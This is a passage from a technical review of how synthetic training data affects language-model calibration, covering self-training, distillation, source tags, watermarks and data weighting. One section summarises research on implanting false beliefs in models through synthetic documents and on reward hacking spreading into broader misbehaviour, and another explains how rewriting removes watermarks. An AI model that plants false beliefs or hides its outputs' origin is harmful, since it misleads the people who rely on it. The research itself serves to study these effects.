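Without the temperature correction, training on reference answers improved the model's calibration, lowering its ECE from 0.391 to about 0.32. The underconfidence appears only when the temperature of 10.5, chosen for the original model, is still in use. A developer who calibrates a model and then trains it further can therefore end up with one that is overconfident or underconfident, even if half the new data is real. Choosing a new temperature lowered the ECE from 0.192 to between 0.07 and 0.08. When the team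 trained a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, on reference answers alone, its ECE was 0.247 with the old temperature and about 0.06 with a new one.

Only a combination of methods both kept confidence close to accuracy and clearly improved the ranking. It consisted of training with focal loss and then choosing a new temperature without using any correct answers. The new temperature lowered the ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, about the level of the standard loop. The AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop after the same temperature adjustment.

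One remedy, keeping only the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident, seemed to make overconfidence worse. Confidence ended 4.6 points above accuracy with this filter, compared with 0.3 points below when a random half was kept. Similar filters provably prevent collapse under some conditions, so a method can protect against collapse and still encourage overconfidence. This result comes from a single run with one filtering rule.

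The comparison of remedies covers one small model and one kind of test. The team read confidence from option letters, and open-ended answers might give different results. Each method had only three runs, and the significance tests don't correct for the number of comparisons. The results also don't show whether focal loss helped in its own right or only because it amounts to less training. Developers often filter generated answers for correctness, but the loop had no outside check on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the remedies would work with filtering.

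### Whether calibration fails before accuracy

Calibration might plausibly get worse before accuracy does, because accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, and a model can become more confident in all its answers without changing any of them. If so, developers could use a rising ECE as an early sign that a model's answers were about to get worse.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report such a warning signal in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They trained open language models from the Pythia family on mixtures with up to half synthetic data. Their main evidence comes from a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems, with 30% synthetic data in each round.

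| Round | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data) | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 |

In these figures, the ECE rises by 75% in the first round while accuracy barely changes. But elsewhere the paper reports a statistically significant fall in accuracy, to 19.3%, for the same model, task, mixture and round. It doesn't reconcile the two accuracy figures. If the 19.3% figure is right, accuracy and calibration deteriorated together, so worsening calibration gave no early warning. The paper also defines confidence as the highest probability of any possible answer, without explaining how to find this for a word problem, whose possible answers can't all be listed.

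Sumit and colleagues originally designed their experiment to test whether calibration worsens before accuracy does, and wrote the criteria into their analysis code before the main runs. One of the three runs supported the claim, while in the other two the uncorrected expected calibration error changed too little to meet the criteria. Accuracy did not fall in any run, so the experiment shows that confidence can shift while accuracy holds, but not that accuracy falls afterwards. The team also cites a study of models fine-tuned on a series of tasks, in which the coverage of uncertainty estimates fell several steps before accuracy did. That result makes the order plausible, but the study didn't test synthetic data.

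### Models that revise their own answers

People also use "self-improvement" for a process without training, in which a model answers a question, then criticises and revises its answer several times. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this process with and without step-by-step reasoning, along with a third method that did involve training. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

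Overconfidence reportedly grew over successive rounds of self-revision. For both models tested, high-confidence answers were less reliable in the fifth round than in the first. This may be a serious problem for anyone who relies on self-revision, but it isn't evidence about training data, because the models' parameters stayed the same throughout.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on an existing set of self-correction examples. Calibration improved for Llama-2 but worsened for the DeepSeek version, whose accuracy also fell. The researchers suspect that the examples suited Llama-2, the weaker model, but clashed with the reasoning style that the DeepSeek version had already learned.

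### A teacher that has seen the solution

In on-policy distillation, a student model can become overconfident by copying a teacher model whose confidence is justified. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. In a popular version, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback from a checker.

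Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of problems unaided and 95% when it is given a worked solution. A confidence of 95% is calibrated when the solution is available, but a student that learns to state 95% and then works without the solution will be overconfident by 45 points, less any improvement in its accuracy. In the earlier coin example, a calibrated generator produced a calibrated student because both made the same forecasts with the same information. Here the student copies a confidence that depends on evidence it won't have. The error also tends toward overconfidence, because developers choose the extra information to help the teacher succeed.

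Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove versions of these claims in *The Illusion of Certainty* and test them on models that state a confidence after each answer. The table gives results for a distillation method in which the teacher sees expert demonstrations. The tasks were answering science questions and choosing the right software tool for a request.

| Model and task | Average confidence, before → after | Confidence minus accuracy, before → after (points) |
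|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% → 97.2% | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1% → 99.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 83.1% → 88.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tools | 91.1% → 98.1% | 36.7 → 30.5 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank after distillation in all four cases, although the paper describes distillation as systematically worsening overconfidence. Confidence rose every time, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more. The rise in confidence explains why the gap didn't shrink further. On science questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 31.0% to 49.1%. If its confidence had stayed at 89.7%, the gap would have fallen to about 41 points instead of 48.

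Distillation can also make stated confidence useless for finding mistakes. For Qwen3-8B on the tool task, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Almost every answer had a stated confidence near 100%, and this measure, unlike AUROC, counts ties as failures. The measure improved in two of the four cases.

Zhang and colleagues propose teaching the answer and the confidence separately. The student attempts each question several times unaided, a checker marks the attempts, and the share of correct ones replaces the confidence figure in the training example, whose text is still synthetic. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.486 to 0.266 without lowering accuracy.

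Giving a teacher model extra information changes both its knowledge and how it writes. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's probabilities are therefore hard to interpret as knowledge that the student could acquire.

### Synthetic data that improved calibration

Synthetic examples can teach a model to be less certain if they contain the right amount of variation. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. In one version, a program drew 16 new numbers for each prompt on each pass through the data, so the training examples covered the spread of possible answers instead of repeating one. The typical distance between the requested distribution and the model's output fell by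 a factor of two to four, including for kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, although some became worse at arithmetic.

This partly fixes the problem that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, which could describe a 70/30 split but always gave the same answer. It doesn't fix factual overconfidence, because a model can draw numbers correctly from a stated distribution and still assign far too much confidence to a wrong date.

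*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) deals with factual confidence more directly. It starts from the observation that when a model is asked whether an answer is correct, the probability it gives to "true" tends to be better calibrated than the confidence it states in words. Training four small models on these true-or-false judgements reduced the ECE by 56–78% without giving them any correct answers. This is consistent with premise 1, because the training added no information about the world. It taught the models to state uncertainty that their probabilities already contained.

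*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident when they assess their own answers. These assessments can therefore be too high even when they are a better signal than stated confidence.

Real data can also show where synthetic examples would help. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Fill In The Gaps*, trained BERT, a small language model, to sort texts into two classes. They used real validation examples to find confidence ranges in which the classifier was at least 3 points overconfident or underconfident. They then gave Llama 2 texts from those ranges, asked for similar ones meant to be easier or harder to classify, depending on the error, and retrained the classifier with the new texts.

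With the best version of the method for each dataset, the ECE fell by 21–33% on five of six datasets and by about 10% on the sixth. Simpler corrections sometimes did better. For product reviews, the ECE fell from 0.060 to 0.040 with synthetic texts and to 0.038 with an ordinary temperature correction. On the smallest dataset, with only 80 test examples, it fell from 0.234 to 0.180 with synthetic texts and to 0.063 with isotonic regression, another standard way of adjusting confidences. However, the synthetic texts often raised accuracy too, which temperature correction can't do. Ba and colleagues show that synthetic data can improve calibration, but they used real examples to find where the classifier was overconfident.

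In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, and tested them on real patients' images. For pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.908 for a classifier trained on the same number of real X-rays. For kidney stones, it was 0.711, compared with 0.749 for a classifier trained on real images. Neither difference was statistically significant.

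The classifiers trained on generated images had better calibration curves on these two tasks than those trained on real images. On other tasks, they generally overestimated patients' risk. Overestimating risk isn't always overconfidence. A model that gives a 30% risk of disease to a patient whose actual risk is 10% is less sure than it should be that the patient is healthy. A classifier can make this error just because its training set has a higher proportion of sick patients than the clinic does, which can also happen with real images. Peng and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the overestimates.

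### Instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and model size

An early comparison seemed to show clearly that generated text harms calibration more than human text. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) taught LLaMA-7B to follow instructions using either Alpaca, a set of examples generated by a GPT model, or the same number of examples from conversations written by volunteers. Both generally harmed calibration, but Alpaca harmed it more, and the damage grew with further passes through the data.

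Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpaca's lack of variety, since the GPT model had expanded it from only 175 human-written tasks. They describe this explanation as mostly intuition, though they support it with a plot in which Alpaca's responses formed tighter clusters. The two datasets also differed in subject and style, and both the model and the generator are now several generations old. The result suggests that repetitive instruction data can cause overconfidence, but it does not measure the effect of current synthetic data.

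Instruction tuning can affect calibration by itself. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compares open models before and after instruction tuning and reports that overconfidence increased in every language tested, even those that were probably absent from the tuning data. A released model trained on synthetic instructions may therefore be overconfident because of instruction tuning rather than because a model wrote the instructions.

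Reinforcement learning is harder still to separate from synthetic data, because the model generates its own answers and then learns from a score. Suppose a yes-or-no question has the answer yes 70% of the time, and each right answer earns one point. A model that answers yes with probability p earns on average

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest when p is 1. Ordinary training on the same outcomes would settle at 70%. The overconfidence comes from the reward, and would arise even if people had written every question and marked every answer. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

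In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, a related method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, using the same data. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B, had already been through reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and further reinforcement learning both made its confidence less reliable.

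Some of the fine-tuning data was synthetic. For mathematics and trivia, the model wrote its own solutions, and the team kept the correct ones. On one set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the original human-written solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The better calibration can't be attributed to synthetic data alone, because the team checked the solutions and the training data included labelled examples from the same seven tasks as the test, with practice in judging whether an answer was correct. Xie and colleagues do show that training on a model's own answers need not make it overconfident when something outside the model selects those answers.

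Reinforcement learning doesn't always raise calibration error either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B on science questions from 0.587 to 0.169, because accuracy rose from 31.0% to 74.5%. A model that states near-100% confidence in every answer becomes better calibrated just by making fewer mistakes. On the tool task, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much.

The effect of model size is also hard to compare across studies, because they measured different kinds of confidence. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities and found that larger Pythia models, all trained on the same data, were generally better calibrated. Zhang and colleagues used the confidence figures that Qwen3 models wrote out after distillation and found no such benefit, with stated confidence close to 100% from 0.6 billion parameters to 32 billion.

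These confounds make it difficult to learn much from the factual overconfidence of released models. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is a useful case because its developers published its training data. Before any distillation, its stated confidence on science questions exceeded its accuracy by 49 points. The gap was 59 points for Qwen3-8B, whose training data is not public. The models differ in size, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and the amount of generated text they learned from, so the 10-point difference can't be attributed to any one of these.

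A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same subjects, one on human text and one mostly on generated text, and measure their confidence on factual questions before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Open projects such as K2-Horizon, which documents trillions of synthetic tokens, provide the model trained mostly on generated text. Training a matching model on human text alone would be very expensive.

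## Marking synthetic data so that a model can tell it from real data

A developer who generates training data knows which documents a model wrote. The student model usually receives those documents mixed with human text and without labels, so its probabilities describe the mixture. The simplest remedy is a source tag, a short marker at the start of each document showing its origin. The student can then learn how real and generated text differ, and a user can put the "real" tag in the prompt.

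### Two sources and one question

Suppose that people answer yes to a question 70% of the time, while a generator answers yes 90% of the time. The training data contain 200 human answers and 800 generated ones. Without tags, the student learns that the probability of yes is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90% = 86%

which is wrong for both sources. Khelifa and colleagues assume this kind of unlabelled mixing in their analysis of diffusion models, because they consider it realistic. With tags, the training penalty splits into two parts. The student minimises both by learning 70% after the real tag and 90% after the synthetic one.

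The tag reduces bias but also reduces precision. The 70% now comes from only 200 answers, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The untagged figure has a standard error of about 1 point, but it is 16 points too high. A neural network doesn't separate the sources this cleanly, because it uses the same parameters for both. Grammar it learns from generated text can help it with real text, but the generator's mistakes can also carry over.

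Incomplete labelling helps less than one might expect. If a developer treats all untagged text as real, any generated answer that lacks a tag distorts the real pool:

| Generated answers with a tag | Human share of the untagged pool | Probability of yes learned from the untagged pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 33% | 83% |
| 90% | 71% | 76% |
| 99% | 96% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

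Tagging half of the generated answers removes less than 3 of the 16 points of error, because the untagged pool still has two generated answers for every human one.

### Tags in machine translation

Translation researchers tested source tags years before synthetic text became common in language model training. To train an English-to-German system with back-translation, they first train a German-to-English system on human translations, then use it to translate a large collection of German text into English. Each resulting pair has generated English and real German.

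Earlier researchers had found that scrambling the generated English improved the final system, and thought the added variety was the reason. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that scrambling helped only by showing the student which sentences were synthetic. To test this, they left the generated sentences intact and put a special token before each one. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

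| Training data | English–German | English–Romanian | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With unmarked back-translations | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With scrambled back-translations | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

In French, untagged synthetic data lowered the score by 3.6 points, while tagged synthetic data raised it by 1.3. But Caswell and colleagues ran each French experiment only once, and their scores were lower than those in earlier work, possibly because of a flaw in their set-up.

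The student had learned to treat the two sources differently. When the team added the synthetic tag to real test sentences, the score fell by 2.9 points and the student copied more words from the English. About 10.7% of its output words also appeared in the source, compared with 8.9% without the tag. This overlap was 11.4% in the back-translated training data and 5.9% in the human translations. Since 8.9% is higher than 5.9%, the student may have picked up some of the generator's patterns even without the tag, although the test sentences also differed from the training data.

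Tags also helped when the team repeated the process for Romanian, using an improved system to produce new back-translations. The score rose by 0.7 points with tags and did not improve without them. Caswell and colleagues caution that the effect is small and that they ran few experiments.

In back-translation, the generated text is the input, so the student learns to write only real German. A language model learns to write the synthetic documents, so forward translation, in which the generated text is the output, is the closer parallel. Caswell and colleagues found that the tag made no substantial difference in forward translation and often lowered the score by about 0.2 points. For German, training with forward translations, tagged or not, produced a worse student than training on human translations alone. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training*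 (2020) also reports no significant gain from tagging generated output. The translation results therefore support tags mainly where the student doesn't learn to imitate the synthetic text.

Developers can also tag each data source separately. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) compares no tags, one shared tag and a separate tag for each of three sources, and suggests that separate tags can help more than a shared one. Training order can replace tags. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) describes training a model on synthetic pairs first and then on human translations. This method scored 1.78 points higher than tagging on English–Vietnamese data.

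### Web addresses in pre-training

Language models can also learn from labels on real text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text. Putting a special token before each biography increased the models' capacity to memorise biographical facts, perhaps because it helped them recognise a useful source. Both sources were synthetic, so the token did not distinguish real text from generated text.

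Gao and colleagues tried the idea on ordinary web pages by putting the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They used plain documents for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The team ran each experiment once.

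Random strings worked as well as the addresses. A tag apparently only has to show which documents belong together, so a tag for synthetic data wouldn't have to contain the word "synthetic".

Putting a web address in the prompt also changed the model's answers. On one common-sense test, accuracy was 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of a forum known for offensive posts. Putting a "real" tag in the prompt might similarly steer a student model towards human text.

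A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% when it was tested without them. A developer who tags every document must therefore add a tag to every prompt or finish training on untagged text. If that final text includes synthetic documents, the student will again learn a mixture of real and synthetic text.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Caswell and colleagues measured calibration. The closest measure in either study is perplexity on real text, which was 13.3 with addresses and 13.2 without, so the addresses did not improve it. These experiments therefore don't test the prediction that a tag would bring the student's 86% down to 70%, which is based on the mathematics of training.

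### Learning which source to trust

A tag might also make a student learn less from an unreliable source. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, then fine-tuned the model on questions about those people and on definitions that linked each string to a person. Definitions that began with one random tag were always right, and those that began with another were always wrong.

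In a second stage, the model saw new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions that could show which were right. It then answered questions about the new strings more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it shrank when the tags had been less reliable in the first stage. However, when the team asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one.

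The model could learn which tag to trust because the questions in the first stage contradicted the false definitions. But if synthetic documents cover a subject that the real data don't, nothing in the training data contradicts their mistakes.

### False documents with warnings attached

A more direct label would tell the model that a document is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to implant false facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

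Researchers in this area count a model as believing a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. By this standard, the model came to believe most of the 24 claims in the study. It used them in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually kept to them when another model argued against them. Its belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, was weaker. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

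Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When the team asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed also made little difference.

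Warnings did little against plausible claims, which is a serious weakness for labels on synthetic training data. A good generator's mistakes are more likely to be wrong but plausible names, dates and figures than errors about the law of gravity.

Slocum and colleagues found only one kind of label that completely prevented belief. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction that the claims were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not always prevent it. They suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers.

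Their standard method already included a neutral tag at the start of every synthetic document. When they tested the model without the tag, it still treated the claims as true. The tag mainly stopped the model from mentioning the claims in unrelated conversations. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) dropped the tag so that the implanted knowledge would come up more readily.

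This seems to contradict the two-source example, in which a tag kept the generator's 90% separate from the human 70%. The difference is probably that the ordinary web pages rarely mentioned baking temperatures, so training didn't penalise the model for using 450°F without the tag. In the two-source example, the 200 human answers provide that correction. A tag may therefore work best on subjects for which the developer also has real data, which are the subjects where the student needs synthetic data least.

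Simple classifiers that the team trained on a smaller model's internal activity could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but failed on the most plausible ones. Implanted beliefs may also have limited influence on behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour, and reports that training on them did not prevent reward hacking from leading to broader misbehaviour.

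Slocum and colleagues mostly measured how often a model's answers agreed with a false claim. Their experiments show that labelled falsehoods can change a model's answers. They did not compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, so the experiments don't show how labelled falsehoods affect calibration.

### Keeping a false fact behind its tag

Training can sometimes confine a false belief to prompts that contain a tag. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly 1,000 facts, most of them false. Each document was preceded by a tag containing its fact. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, the training data also included ordinary instructions without a tag, paired with the original model's answers.

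The result depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. When a false fact appeared in the tag, three learning rates produced the same level of belief after 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level at the lowest rate, but the model started to believe the facts at twice and four times that rate. A developer who tested the model only with tags would have missed this difference.

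Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. The model trained with tags kept most of the original model's ability to distinguish real from fictional, while models that had each learned one false fact from untagged documents lost much of it.

However, these tags included the facts, so the model could read a fact in the prompt and had less need to store it. A general tag such as "synthetic" doesn't include the facts, so the results for Qwen3-8B don't show that such a tag would limit the effect of a generator's errors, even at a low learning rate.

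### Labels outside the laboratory

Labels are most reliable when a developer generates the data and keeps a record. The K2 Team, for example, documented which models wrote its mathematics solutions and which one rewrote them. A developer can copy such a record directly into a tag. Text from elsewhere is harder to label. Myakala and colleagues note that companies also receive documents from partners without a record of their source. Developers can try to screen such text statistically, but many other defences against collapse require them to know beforehand which data is synthetic.

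Web addresses are one label that remains available at large scale, and Gao and colleagues point out that many training corpora already include them. But an address identifies a website rather than an author, so it can't distinguish human posts from generated ones on the same forum.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its output. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at each step, and the generator favours one half. A 200-token passage without a watermark would contain about 100 tokens from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is almost six standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

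Rewriting can remove the pattern. If another model replaces three quarters of the tokens without using the key, the expected count falls from 140 to 110, which could easily arise by chance. The K2 Team rewrote mathematics solutions as study guides and debates, which could erase a watermark. Detecting the watermark also requires the key or access to a detector, and people who run an open model themselves can leave the watermark out.

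Content credentials are signed records attached to a file, such as an image, that describe the file's origin and edits. The signature makes changes to the record detectable. But a screenshot or text copied out of a document doesn't carry the record, so a missing record doesn't show that a person made the content.

A copy archived before generative AI became common is better evidence that a person wrote the text than a date printed on a web page, which the owner can change. But old text isn't necessarily accurate, and it contains nothing about later events. If a developer gave the "real" tag only to archived documents, the student would learn to associate the tag with old information as well as human writing. A user who put the tag in a prompt might then get outdated answers.

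### How much a labelled record is worth

Even a perfect label identifies only the source of the data, not how much real data the generator was trained on. In the earlier coin example, output from a generator trained on three real flips would carry the same "synthetic" tag as output from one trained on 1,000.

Labels let an analyst with 100 real values and 900 generated ones ignore the generated values and calculate a valid error bar from the real ones. That is the right choice if the generator was trained only on those 100 values. If it was also trained on other real data, ignoring its output wastes information. To use the generated values and still correct the error bar, the analyst needs to know how many real records the generator was trained on or, for Rubin's rules, which values came from the same synthetic dataset.

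A data producer could record these details, along with the sampling temperature and the result of any outside check. But tagging a record with them wouldn't make the student model give it the appropriate weight. In ordinary training, every token counts equally towards the penalty, whether it follows a "real" or "synthetic" tag, unless the developer weights some tokens differently.

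## Weighting, checking and recalibrating with real data

A label shows which records came from a generator, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give those records. The developer can use real data to help make that decision, and also to measure the generator's errors, check its output, or correct the student's confidence after training.

### The best weight for a synthetic source

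Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a population average and has 100 real values with a standard deviation of 10. A source with no access to those values supplies 900 synthetic ones, which have the same standard deviation but center 1 above the true average. The analyst averages each set, then combines the two averages, with a weight of α on the synthetic average and 1 − α on the real one.

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. Here it is

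(1 − α)² × 10²/100 + α² × (10²/900 + 1²)

The real values contribute only noise, with a variance of 1.00. The synthetic values contribute noise with a variance of 0.11 and a squared bias of 1.00. With real data alone, the mean squared error is 1.00. If every record counts equally, the synthetic average has a weight of 0.9 and the error is 0.91, almost all of it from the bias. The best weight is

α = 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.11 + 1.00) = 0.47

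which lowers the error to 0.53, about what 190 real values would give. An unlimited supply of synthetic values would lower it only to 0.50, because the bias would remain.

The result is very different if the generator was fitted to the same 100 real values. As the earlier example of such a mixture showed, the synthetic values then add only noise, so the mean squared error is

1.00 + α² × 0.11

which is lowest when α is zero. The analyst should ignore the synthetic values completely, as premise 1 of the argument about synthetic data implies.

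A generator fitted to other real data falls between these cases. If it learned from 100 other real values and has no bias of its own, its average is typically off by 1, so the best weight is again 0.47. If it learned from 10,000, the best weight is 0.89 and the error falls to 0.11.

### Good weights with bad intervals

The best weight minimises the estimate's error, but the usual error bar can still be too short. The table again uses the source that is off by 1. The standard errors in the table account for the noise in both sets of values but not for the bias.

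| Weight of the synthetic average | Mean squared error | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.47 (best weight) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 86% |
| 0.90 (equal weight per record) | 0.91 | 0.32 | 19% |
| 1 (synthetic data only) | 1.11 | 0.33 | 15% |

The analyst could widen the interval to allow for the bias, but 100 real values are too few to measure it well. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.05, so a bias of 1 is hard to distinguish from no bias or a bias of 3. If the source is off by 3, a weight of 0.47 gives a mean squared error of 2.3, more than twice that of the real data alone.

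### Weights in model training

Developers can weight training data in the same way, by multiplying the penalty for each record by a weight. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) studied this method for surrogate data, meaning any cheaper substitute for the data a developer wants. For estimating an average, they derive the formula above and point out that using the best weight always beats using real data alone, however biased the surrogate source is, although the best weight gets smaller as the bias grows.

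To find that weight, Jain and colleagues recommend trying several and testing each resulting model on held-out real data. They also give a formula that predicts the error of any mixture from the errors of models trained on each source separately. In their tests, they added Rotten Tomatoes film reviews to IMDB ones, one set of labelled photographs to another, and records of male cancer patients to those of female patients. A well-chosen weight generally reduced the error, while adding more surrogate data at equal weight sometimes increased it. None of these surrogates came from a generator fitted to the main sample. Data from such a generator would have violated the assumption that the two sources are independent.

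Dohmatob and colleagues tested the same method in *Strong Model Collapse* and found that the best weight for synthetic data was close to zero, so weighting could not prevent collapse. The formula for an average may explain why the two papers differ. With 10,000 real values instead of 100, the variance of the real data's average falls to 0.01, and the best weight for a source that is off by 1 falls from 0.47 to about 0.01. Weighting therefore helps most when real data are scarce, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues studied what happens as datasets grow.

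The best weight for generated answers can also be tiny when the generator is badly biased. In the earlier example of 200 human answers (70% yes) and 800 generated ones (90% yes), the generator's error of 20 percentage points is much larger than the human answers' standard error of about 3 points. The best weight is therefore less than 3%, which gives an estimate of 70.5%.

### Weights over repeated rounds

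In repeated training, synthetic data can carry information from real data that the developer no longer has. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studied a loop in which each round combines newly collected real data with output from the previous model. The developer then discards the real data, perhaps because a privacy law limits how long a company may keep it.

Let w be the weight of the new real data and k the number of real records per synthetic record. Let V be the long-run variance of the estimated average, as a multiple of the variance from one round of real data. After many rounds, V stops changing, so

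V = w² + (1 − w)² × (V + k)

The first term is the noise in the new real data. The second contains the previous model's error, V, and the noise added by sampling from that model, k. The weight that minimises V is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

and V is then equal to w. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, both are about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. If every record counted equally, V would be 0.67. The difference grows with the share of synthetic data. With nine synthetic records for each real one, the best weight reduces V to 0.28, while equal weighting gives 0.53.

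The same formula holds for many standard models when samples are large, if the model has the right form and the weight stays fixed. A developer who could keep the real data from each round would do even better, since ten rounds would reduce V to 0.10.

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same golden-ratio weight for one kind of model with more parameters than data points. Each round used new real and synthetic responses to the same inputs, and the best weight for the real responses was at least one half in every setting studied. Dey and Donoho show that a simple random process describes the behavior of many standard models under such schemes when samples are large, so researchers can compare weighting schemes by simulation before training any models.

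### Measuring the generator's error

Prediction-powered inference uses real data to measure how wrong the synthetic data are, and then subtracts the error. Simeone and Romano describe the method in their review. It applies when researchers have many real inputs, such as people whose age and occupation they know, but real outcomes for only a few of them. A model predicts the outcome for everyone. For an average, the estimate is

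average prediction for people without real outcomes + average of (real outcome − prediction) for people with them

Suppose a model predicts test scores for 10,000 people, and the predictions average 53.0. Another 100 people, chosen at random from the same population, take the test. Their real scores average 49.5, while the model's predictions for them average 52.0. The predictions are therefore about 2.5 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 53.0 − 2.5 = 50.5.

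The error bar includes the uncertainty in this correction. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 and its predictions one of 8, the standard error is

√(6²/100 + 8²/10,000) = 0.61

Three ways of analysing these data give very different intervals:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the 10,000 predictions as real scores | 53.0 | 52.8 to 53.2 |
| Use only the 100 real scores (standard deviation 10) | 49.5 | 47.5 to 51.5 |
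| Prediction-powered inference | 50.5 | 49.3 to 51.7 |

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the last row comes from having real scores for only 100 people. A million more predictions would hardly narrow the interval, as should be the case when only the amount of synthetic data grows.

The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, but poor predictions can make it less precise than an estimate from the real data alone. The full method therefore multiplies every prediction by a number λ, which researchers choose to make the variance small. If λ is zero, the method ignores the model. With a good choice of λ and many predictions, the variance falls to about 1 − ρ² times its value with real data alone, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real outcomes. The correlation in the example is 0.8, so the error bar is about 40% shorter than with real scores alone. When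 Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to predict individuals' survey answers, the correlation averaged 0.20, which would shorten the error bar by only 2%.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. The people with and without real outcomes must come from the same population, so the method isn't valid for invented respondents, whose ages and occupations may also be unrealistic. The model must not have trained on the 100 real scores, because its errors on them would then probably be smaller than on everyone else.

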